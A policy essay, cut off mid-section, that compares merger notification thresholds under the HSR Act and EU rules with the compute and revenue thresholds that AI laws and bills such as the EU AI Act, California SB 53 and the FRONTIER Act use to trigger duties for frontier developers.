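# Reporting Large AI Training Runs: What Merger Notification Teaches About Size Thresholds

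## How merger notification works and what a compute threshold is

Premerger notification is a duty to tell a competition authority about a merger before completing it. Companies must report deals above a certain value and usually don't have to report smaller ones. The United States created its system with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976, or HSR Act, and many other countries now have one. Legislators have recently begun writing similar rules for artificial intelligence. These rules set a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation, and attach legal duties to any AI model trained with more than that amount.

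Anyone who drafts such a rule has to decide what to measure, how to add up the parts, how to keep the threshold up to date, what to do about dangerous cases below it, and how to find developers who should report but don't. Merger authorities have worked on the same problems for fifty years, while companies have looked for ways around the rules. How useful that experience is for AI depends on how closely training a model resembles buying a company.

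### Why the United States began to ask for notice

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which the US Congress passed in 1914, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. But the Act did not require companies to announce mergers. The two agencies that enforce Section 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, often learned of a deal only after the companies had completed it. They then had to sue to break up the merged company.

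The El Paso Natural Gas case troubled Congress. Baer (1996), who ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, recounted it in a speech for the HSR Act's twentieth anniversary. El Paso was the sole supplier of gas to California. Pacific Northwest, a pipeline company, had spare gas and wanted to sell it there, so El Paso bought the company. The Justice Department sued. After seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to divest Pacific Northwest "without delay", but the divestiture took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso earned $10 million for each year it kept the illegally acquired company.

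Because delay helped the merging companies, a company that expected a challenge had every reason to close its deal quickly and quietly, a practice known as the "midnight merger", and then to litigate slowly. Baer cites a count showing that the government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a deal until the court rules on it, in only 50 of those cases. He infers that the agencies failed to detect close to 70 percent of the problem mergers in time. That probably reads too much into the figure, since by his own account the agencies sometimes knew of a deal but could not assemble a case before it closed.

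The government won about 90 percent of its merger cases in roughly that period, but winning did not help much. A Professor Elzinga examined what happened afterwards and judged the relief "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in about 90 percent of the cases he studied. He found four successes. In three of them the government had stopped the merger before completion, and the fourth was a purchase of stock. Four successes at that rate imply a sample of only about forty cases, all judged by one scholar, but they occurred in the kinds of cases where one would expect relief to succeed.

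The reason is that a completed merger is hard to undo. Managers replace or sell the acquired firm's equipment, combine its technology and trademarks with the buyer's, and move or dismiss its staff. After five or six years of litigation, there may be no separate business left to restore. In a speech quoted in the FTC's history of the law, Representative Peter Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, compared undoing a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet".

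That history also describes an earlier scheme. In the late 1960s the FTC used its investigative powers to demand sixty days' warning of certain mergers, at first in a few industries such as cement and food distribution. From 1969 it extended the demand to any company under its jurisdiction with at least $250 million in assets or sales that was buying one with at least $10 million. Even with a size threshold and a notice requirement, the scheme did not work well, because the FTC had no power to make companies wait. They could file their report and close the deal while officials were still reading it, and they had no reason to hurry when officials asked for more information. The agency began to retreat from the programme in 1974.

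In 1976 Congress added the waiting period after filing, during which the parties may not complete the deal. Baer illustrates the difference with a second gas case. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying natural gas to Salt Lake City, proposed to buy half of Kern River, its only potential competitor. The FTC investigated before the deal closed and found evidence that the prospect of competition was already holding prices down. It authorised a suit, and the companies dropped the deal within months. Baer was praising a law that his own agency administers, and two gas cases prove little about what happens on average. But it is clear enough that under the HSR Act the companies are the ones that lose from delay.

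### One deal through the HSR Act

A recent case shows the whole procedure. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a large maker of artificial heart valves, agreed to buy JenaValve Technology, which was developing a valve for patients whose aortic valve leaks. Doctors can insert it through a blood vessel, without open-heart surgery. According to Fierce Biotech's *FTC aims to stop Edwards' acquisition of JenaValve*, the price was $500 million upfront and another $445 million if the product met regulatory and revenue milestones.

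The size test comes first. The HSR Act (section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) sets two thresholds for the value of a deal. Companies must report a deal above the higher threshold whatever their own size, unless an exemption applies. Between the two thresholds, they must report only if their own sales or assets are large enough. Below the lower threshold, they need not report. The lower threshold was $119.5 million when Edwards made its offer and has been $133.9 million since February 2026 (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, 2026, *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments*). The JenaValve deal was several times the lower threshold, so it had to be reported.

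For a deal of that size, the buyer and seller must both file forms with the FTC and the Justice Department describing the transaction, the industry and their own businesses. The two agencies decide which of them will investigate. A waiting period begins, normally lasting thirty days. During that time the agency can let the deal proceed early, let the waiting period expire, or extend it by issuing a "second request" for documents and data. The FTC stresses in its guide that the parties may close once the last waiting period ends unless a court order stops them.

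For nearly all deals, the review ends there. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*. The agencies were allowed to issue a second request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or about 2 percent.

The FTC took the JenaValve deal past the reporting stage to substantive review, the examination of whether a notified project is harmful. The problem it found had little to do with the price. Through a subsidiary called JC Medical, Edwards already owned the only other valve of this kind in American clinical trials. If one company controlled both, the FTC argued in its complaint, *In the Matter of Edwards Lifesciences Corp. and JenaValve Technology, Inc.*, it would have less reason to bring either to patients quickly and might abandon one. As early as November 2024, officials asked whether Edwards would sell JC Medical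 to resolve the problem, but Edwards repeatedly refused. The FTC sued in August 2025, and the companies abandoned the deal after a federal court held a six-day hearing and granted a preliminary injunction in January 2026.

A year and a half had passed since the agreement, which is slow. But JenaValve was still a separate company, so there was no merged company to break up.

The other main model is the EU Merger Regulation, which requires companies to notify the European Commission of a merger if their turnover (annual sales) is large enough. They too must wait. The main difference is that the Commission can prohibit a merger itself, subject to appeal, whereas the American agencies must persuade a judge to stop one. Large deals often go through both systems and several others. The $35 billion merger of the software companies Synopsys and Ansys, for example, went before authorities in the United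 States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea.

### Reporting is not permission

The HSR Act's notification threshold determines which deals must be reported, not which are dangerous. The Act "does not affect legality, only reportability", as the economist Wollmann writes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to a merger of two small-town hospitals just as it does to a merger of two oil companies, and the agencies may challenge either.

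Under the U.S. Code, an agency's failure to act during the waiting period "shall not bar any proceeding" against the same acquisition at any later time, so a company that has filed, waited and heard nothing does not hold a licence.

Edwards's purchase of JC Medical shows that a small, unreported deal can still come within the FTC's reach. Edwards bought the company for $115 million plus milestone payments, one day before agreeing to buy JenaValve, and filed nothing. The FTC later alleged that the parties had arranged the price to stay under the reporting threshold, which they deny. When officials looked for a way to let the JenaValve deal proceed, they asked Edwards to sell JC Medical.

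Reporting still matters a great deal in practice, because an authority cannot challenge a merger it hasn't heard of. A threshold therefore affects how likely the law is to be enforced, even though it doesn't change the law itself. The two agencies took action against eighteen transactions in fiscal year 2025, and only two of those were unreported, according to the FTC.

### What a training run is and how to count it

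A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which developers repeatedly expose the model to data, shifting the parameters a little each time to improve the model's output. A training run is this whole process, which usually takes weeks or months on thousands of chips.

Training a model takes arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic can serve as a measure of the training run's size. One step, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is easy to confuse this total with a computer's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which depends on how long the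 car is driven as well as how fast it goes.

Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer on the same hardware because no developer keeps every chip fully busy.

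In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large and varied body of data. This stage has traditionally used most of the compute. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it better at law or programming, or more inclined to follow instructions. A related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model according to people's ratings of its answers. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and no more than about 14 percent among the large models known to them in 2024. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. These later stages can therefore matter more than their share of compute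 suggests, which makes it difficult for a law to specify what counts toward a threshold.

A compute threshold turns the total into a legal trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold in general as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and places those who exceed that value under more scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it on returning to office. American state laws and federal bills use the term "frontier developer" for a company that trains a model above their threshold.

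### Why lawmakers chose compute

The strongest reason for using compute is that a rule requiring advance notice needs a quantity developers can know in advance, and few other measures of an AI model qualify. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists, and can count users only after release. But engineers can estimate compute before training from the model's design and the amount of data they plan to use. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would thus take about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies make this calculation anyway, because they have to reserve the chips and find the money.

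Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold exempts developers who can't afford large runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out salaries and experiments, so the full cost would be higher. Most university laboratories and small firms could not afford even $7 million. Merger law exempts small deals for much the same reason, because the paperwork would probably cost more than the information in it was worth.

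The third reason, that compute tracks capability, is contested. It rests on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of error in its predictions. More compute lowers loss quite reliably, and lower loss tends to improve ability at real tasks, though less reliably. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to coarse scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that coarse scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. The risk a model poses also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

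Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute as a measure. They object that it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, and that developers increasingly use compute when the model answers questions rather than when it is trained. They think compute should not stand alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, its best use may be as an easy first screen for cases that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler, who favour the measure, recommend nearly the same use, so drafters can rely on that advice with some confidence.

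### How far a training run resembles a merger

The HSR Act also provides an inexpensive first screen. A deal's value is a poor predictor of whether it will hurt competition, just as a count of operations is a poor predictor of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. But both numbers are quick to obtain, and both limit how many cases get a slow, expensive review. That review involves reading internal documents and interviewing customers for a merger, and testing abilities and safeguards for an AI model.

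AI law, however, sometimes uses one threshold to decide both who must report and much of what they must do afterwards. Companies whose merger crosses the HSR threshold must file and wait. A model that crosses the threshold in the AI Act is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A misplaced threshold does more harm when more duties depend on it. Heim and Koessler would base the required safeguards mainly on test results and keep criminal law and liability for damage in force for models of every size, roughly as Section 7 applies to mergers of every size, including those below the HSR threshold.

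The case for advance notice also applies only partly to AI training. Congress wanted early notice of mergers because it had seen courts fail to reverse them. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers far more easily than El Paso could give back a pipeline. But if the developer has published the parameters, or a thief has copied them during training, no authority can recall them. A FLOP count does not distinguish models that can be switched off from those that can no longer be recalled.

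It is harder to define what a company should report for a model than for a merger. The parties to a merger sign a contract, name a price and close on a specific date, and until then the authority can still prevent everything it is worried about. A model has no equivalent date, because its developer pre-trains it, fine-tunes it, releases it and keeps changing it, and other companies may train a published model further. A legislator can tie the report to the start of pre-training, the end of it or the day of release, but the model will gain some of its abilities too early or too late for whichever moment is chosen. The size of a training run is also less certain than the price of a merger, since a buyer and a seller bargain over the price, while the FLOP total comes from the developer's own records. The companies that rent out the chips could help to check that total.

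Finally, far fewer companies train the most capable AI models than take part in mergers. American authorities receive notice of about two thousand deals a year, from companies in every industry. When Bommasani and colleagues gave examples of the most capable models of March 2025, they named eight developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. A regulator can identify these companies without a threshold, but it still needs to learn what they are training and when, and to notice newcomers. Having so few developers makes close supervision practical, but it also makes a rule hard to evaluate. Economists can measure a merger threshold's effect by comparing thousands of deals above and below it. For many years there will be too few AI developers to provide similar evidence, and until then much of what we can know about how companies behave around a size threshold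 has to come from fields like merger control.

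## Choosing what the threshold measures

Nobody knows how harmful a merger or an AI model will be until it is examined, so a rule for choosing which ones to examine has to measure something simpler. Merger laws have used the value of the deal, the size of the companies, their turnover, and their share of supply, meaning the portion of a product or service they provide in a country. Each measure misses some harmful deals. AI laws mostly measure compute, but those that also use a company's revenue have a gap that merger authorities already know from turnover thresholds.

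### Four ways to measure a merger

Deal value is the easiest of the four to find, because the buyer and seller have to agree on a price anyway. A high price also suggests that the buyer expects to gain something, though not whether the gain will come at customers' expense. But a threshold based on deal value misses cheap deals in small markets. For example, the only two hospitals in a town may merge for less than the HSR Act's lower threshold and leave patients with no other hospital in town.

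A test of company size measures the buyer and the target, usually by their sales or assets. It spares small firms the paperwork. But if both sides have to be large, a very large company can buy a small, promising competitor without notifying regulators.

The EU Merger Regulation measures size by turnover alone. Under its main test, a merger must be notified if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Companies already have these figures in their accounts, and the figures show where a company does business, which the price of the deal does not. However, turnover records what customers paid last year, so a company that gives its product away or is still developing it has almost none.

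Share of supply comes closest to what merger authorities worry about. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate when the merging companies together supply at least a quarter of some good or service in the country and the merger increases that share. But the authority itself decides how to describe the good or service. In 2019 it used this test to examine the American company Sabre's purchase of Farelogix, an American maker of airline software. The British business it relied on was Farelogix's work for one airline, British Airways. A tribunal upheld the authority's reasoning in 2021.

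A vague threshold does less harm in the UK than it would elsewhere, because companies there notify mergers voluntarily. Where filing is compulsory, a company needs to know whether it has to file. The International Competition Network, an association of merger authorities, therefore recommends thresholds based on sales or assets and advises against using market share.

The HSR Act combines deal value with company size. For deals valued between the current thresholds of $133.9 million and $535.5 million, companies must file only if one side has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. If the smaller side is a target that doesn't manufacture anything, only its assets count toward the $26.8 million.

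Suppose a large company buys a software start-up for $300 million. The start-up has $20 million in assets and $40 million in annual sales, so neither company has to file. If the start-up made chips instead, its sales would be enough to require both companies to file. At a price of $600 million, both would have to file whether or not it made chips.

The exemption spares small businesses, but it also covers start-ups that own little besides their code, and a dominant company may well want to buy such start-ups. The upper threshold limits this problem because deals above it must be reported however small the target is.

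### Facebook and WhatsApp

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million monthly users. WhatsApp charged users little or nothing, and the price was more than 1,800 times its 2013 revenue of $10.2 million.

In the United States, the price alone required the companies to report the deal, and the FTC let it go ahead. In Europe, the turnover test did not require them to notify the Commission, because WhatsApp's worldwide revenue was a small fraction of the €250 million needed within the EU. Germany could not review the deal under its own turnover rules either, although tens of millions of Germans used the service.

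The Commission examined the purchase only because Facebook asked it to. EU law lets companies request a single review by the Commission when at least three member states could review the deal. Three could review this one, including Spain and the United Kingdom, where market share could also trigger a review. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in October 2014.

It isn't clear that anyone should have stopped Facebook from buying WhatsApp. The FTC changed its mind and sued in 2020 to undo that purchase and the earlier one of Instagram, but it lost in November 2025. The WhatsApp deal is therefore good evidence that turnover tests miss important deals, but rather weak evidence that they miss harmful ones. The first point is what matters for a reporting rule, because the rule exists to let officials examine what is reported.

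Germany responded in 2017 by adding a test of deal value. Companies must now notify a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has hardly any turnover, provided the companies meet other turnover conditions and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Austria introduced a similar test the same year, at €200 million. India followed in September 2024 with a threshold of 20 billion rupees, then about $240 million.

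The price of a deal does not show where the target operates. A rule based only on price would make two American companies file in Austria over a target with no Austrian customers, so Austria, Germany and India also require the target to be active locally. India counts a digital service as having substantial operations there if at least 10 percent of its users worldwide are in the country. Germany and Austria also consider user numbers but leave more to judgment.

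They all kept turnover, the older measure, for ordinary companies and added deal value to catch the unusual ones, which is easier than looking for one measure that works for every company.

### What the AI laws count

Training compute has more in common with deal value than with turnover. Both measure how much someone is putting into a project, whether or not it has earned anything yet. A model can cross 10^26 FLOP before it has any customers. Several American laws and bills add a test of the developer's revenue, which does depend on customers.

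The table shows the main AI triggers as of early December 2026. In the state laws, "large" is a legal category based on revenue.

| Rule | Measure and level | Who it covers | Notice of a training run? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Yes | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
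| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, through notice of the model | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No | In force since January 2026 |
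| New York RAISE Act | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No; large developers register | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; a revenue test for "large" developers | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
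| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; revenue and AI spending over 36 months for higher tiers | Frontier developers in three tiers | No; the two higher tiers register | House bill; sponsor released a revised summary in November 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models; the sponsors' announcement gives no figure | Frontier developers | Main check is testing before deployment | House discussion draft |
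| MONITOR Act | "The most advanced" AI, in the sponsor's words | Developers of advanced models | Main check is approval before release | Announced in the Senate, December 2026 |

Only the executive order and the AI Act require notice of a training run. The order required companies to tell the government about training they were planning or carrying out, as well as about finished models. The AI Act requires notice of the model, but the duty can begin before the model exists, because a provider must give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

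The state laws place their duties on the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins to train a model above the threshold, but it does not have to report that it has begun. It must report serious safety incidents and publish information when it releases the model. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028.

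*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks. That would be progress, but officials would learn from these frameworks how a company says it manages risk, not what it is training. A similar merger rule would make the largest companies publish their acquisition policies but let them keep each acquisition secret until it closed.

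California added its revenue test to protect start-ups. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue test to the existing compute test for a "large developer". By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition.

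*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three bills in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and all would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, including internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators working inside a company would probably hear about a large training run well before release, but only as a side effect of working there.

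The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have so far described its reach in general terms. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" but gives no figure. In a release on the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff promises oversight of "the most advanced" AI development. Companies cannot tell from such phrases whether they are covered, so the definitions in the legal text will determine who has to comply.

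An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal does use a compute threshold, again 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Here too, the government would first examine a model after it had been trained.

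### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate trigger of these proposals. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that could have overridden the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to the "large" category.

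*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks after the draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its central part into a separate bill, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan released an updated summary on 19 November, in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, a change from the July text.

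The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines its lowest tier by compute, with no revenue test. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though it is difficult to decide how to add these up. Developers in this tier must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks when they deploy it, and they must tell the government about critical safety incidents.

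A frontier developer enters the second tier if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development. Both figures cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates, meaning other companies under the same control. These "large frontier developers" must write and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department. They must also report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use only internally, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

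The third tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would qualify. They would have to meet the lower tiers' duties and also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess their safety work continuously.

The spending test counts money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The list does not include the cost of running a finished model for customers. Accounting treatment does not affect what counts. If a company buys $900 million of chips, the portion for development counts in full when the company pays it or becomes liable for it, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years.

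The long window matters most to fast-growing companies. A new developer that spends $50 million a month reaches $1 billion after twenty months. The bill requires a new calculation on the first day of each month, so the company would join the second tier almost at once if it also met the revenue requirement. An established company cannot leave the tier by cutting its spending for one year, because the two earlier years still count.

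In a statement published with the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the spending test as a way to leave smaller innovators alone. Spending is a better measure than revenue for that purpose, since a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI is not a small innovator. But the bill also requires revenue. WhatsApp would have failed the $50 million test in 2014. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded in 2024, raised $3 billion within a year without a product to sell. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it could spend billions and still owe only the duties of the lowest tier.

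Whether a company meets the bill's revenue threshold might depend on its interest income. A company with $3 billion in the bank can earn far more than $50 million in interest over three years, and the bill's definitions don't specify whether "gross revenues" include interest. The definition of an affiliate has a similar defect. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a slip, since American laws normally cover both direct and indirect control.

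The HSR Act's test of company size applies only to mid-sized deals, not to those above $535.5 million. Neither California's law nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent cutoff, so a developer without revenue stays in the lowest tier whether it uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP or a hundred times as much. A simple fix could be to impose the full set of duties on every developer above a higher compute threshold, for example 10^27 FLOP. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, such a run would cost around $700 million in chip rental alone, so the change would affect few start-ups. Dropping the revenue requirement and relying on spending would have much the same effect.

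### Regulating the company instead of the model

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that frontier AI rules should apply mainly to companies. The rules could cover a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a threshold. Rules about particular models and uses would still have a role, but a smaller one.

This approach has much in its favor. Some tasks belong to a company as a whole, such as protecting model parameters from theft, giving staff a safe way to raise concerns and controlling internal use of unreleased models. A developer may train many models in a year, and it would be odd for its security duties to depend on which one passed 10^26 FLOP. A spending measure also counts experiments that never become part of a final training run. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such work had used most of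 OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

A company's total spending on AI is a poor guide to what it is making. A carmaker could spend a billion dollars on self-driving software, or a retailer on product recommendations, and neither would have much need for a plan to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by applying its spending test only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

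The other limitation of a company test is that officials learn which companies to watch, but not when something happens. The EU's Digital Markets Act links the two for mergers. The Commission designates very large online platforms as "gatekeepers", which must then tell it about every digital company they intend to buy, even one with no turnover. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has had either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years or a market value of €75 billion.

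An AI law could work the same way. Developers that a regulator had already designated would report every training run above a low compute threshold, and everyone else would report only runs above a higher one. The designated companies can afford the paperwork, and they are few enough that a regulator can read their reports. The law would still need the higher threshold to cover newcomers, because a regulator cannot designate a company it has not heard of. Compute works well for that threshold because a company can check its own plans against it without waiting to be designated.

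A drafter who wants better safety practices at the largest companies has good reason to base the threshold on the company, but a drafter who wants advance notice of training runs has to measure the runs themselves.

### Testing abilities and counting users

If the concern is that a model might help someone make a weapon, the threshold could measure whether it can. Like share of supply in merger control, ability is roughly a measure that is closer to the harm than size is, but much easier to argue about. A model may fail a test and then pass it with better instructions or access to a search engine, so someone has to decide which result counts. The tests also cannot be run before training.

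A capability trigger would also discourage developers from testing thoroughly if their duties began only when they found a dangerous ability. Under a compute threshold, a developer has the same duties whatever it finds, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid testing.

Legislators have mostly used capability as a second test, after compute. The California Assembly's analysis from July 2025 describes amendments that required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one and document their response. The FRONTIER Act similarly calls for large developers to identify the thresholds they use and to assess each frontier model against them. Both apply these duties to developers based on compute, then use capability test results to help determine what precautions are needed. The weakness is that developers write the capability thresholds themselves,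 so two companies could treat the same capability differently.

The AI Act also separates the two steps. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may present evidence that the model does not have "high-impact capabilities". The burden of proof falls on the provider, which knows the model best. Merging companies have no such option at the reporting stage and must file even if they think their deal is harmless.

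The number of users measures how many people a model might affect. Dean Ball, a policy writer, uses monthly active users as a threshold in a draft federal statute. Under the AI Act, the Commission also considers a model's reach, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

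User numbers are a good measure for harms that grow with exposure, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot. They work much less well for catastrophic misuse, because one customer planning an attack may matter more than a million who want help with homework. The count is also zero for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Nobody knows how many people use a model whose parameters have been published, because they can copy and run it without telling anyone. A company's existing user base could still help a regulator decide whom to designate.

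### Compute spent after training

Bommasani and colleagues objected that developers increasingly use compute at inference, when a model answers questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and other developers soon released similar models. With more time, such a model can try several approaches and check its work, and it tends to do better on hard problems in mathematics and programming. This extra compute does not count toward a training threshold, so two models on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP could have similar abilities if users let the smaller one reason for longer.

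Counting inference too would not help much, because even a very long stretch of reasoning uses far less compute than training. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. The model in the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, therefore needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. Writing ten million tokens of reasoning on a single difficult problem, many times the length of a long novel, would take 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training total.

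Suppose the model has 100 million users and each receives 1,500 tokens a day, or about a thousand words. After 300 days, the developer will have used as much compute to generate answers as to train the model, not counting the compute used to read the questions. If a law added inference to the total, the total would mostly reflect how many customers the developer had. A popular model would cross the threshold even if it gave only short answers, while a small group using a model intensively on a weapons problem would add very little to its total. The developer also could not know the total in advance, because it depends on what people ask.

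Defenders of compute thresholds reply that training compute is only a first filter, and that a later evaluation can take inference into account. Evaluators can test a reported model with as much time and as many attempts as a well-funded attacker could afford. This is a good answer for models above the threshold.

This answer is weaker for models below the threshold. A first filter can safely catch too much, because the review that follows will clear the harmless cases. But if it catches too little, no later stage corrects the mistake, because nobody examines the models it missed. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much a smaller model gains from extra inference. If even a large amount leaves it well behind the models above the threshold, the filter still picks out the most capable ones. If the smaller model can catch up on the problems that matter, the threshold is in the wrong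 place for those problems.

Germany added a second test after its turnover test missed the WhatsApp deal, and Executive Order 14110 also had a second test. It required companies to report training runs and also very large computing clusters, which it defined as closely connected machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. It could also run many copies of a finished model. Companies had to report the cluster whether they intended to use it for training or inference.

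## How companies have avoided merger notification, and the rules written in response

A company that wants to avoid reporting a merger can lower the price, shrink the target, split the purchase into parts, buy through entities that the rules treat as unrelated, or arrange a deal that doesn't legally count as a purchase. American companies have tried all of these since 1976. Some methods are lawful and still work, while others led to lawsuits or new rules. AI developers could use similar methods, such as splitting one training run into several, so anyone drafting a compute threshold has reason to study which methods worked for mergers.

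### Pricing a deal just under the threshold

The simplest method is to agree on a price slightly below the threshold, currently $133.9 million. This is legal even when the companies do it to escape review. The FTC gives the example of a buyer who keeps an open-market share purchase below the threshold to avoid review. The buyer breaks no reporting rule because the purchase really is below the threshold. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a review by the law firm HSF Kramer, applies the same reasoning to a negotiated price.

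A buyer who wants a price below the notification threshold usually has to compensate the seller in another way. Suppose the founder of a private company wants $140 million for it. She might accept $130 million plus a five-year job that pays $2 million a year more than she could earn elsewhere. The buyer can also offer an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. An earnout's value is unknown at signing, which gives the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. Edwards's purchase of JC Medical, priced just under the threshold, also included payments that depended on later milestones.

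In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to list a decade of unreported acquisitions. According to Wollmann, some of these deals would have crossed the reporting threshold if debt, deferred pay and milestone payments had counted toward their value.

### Deals that cluster below the threshold

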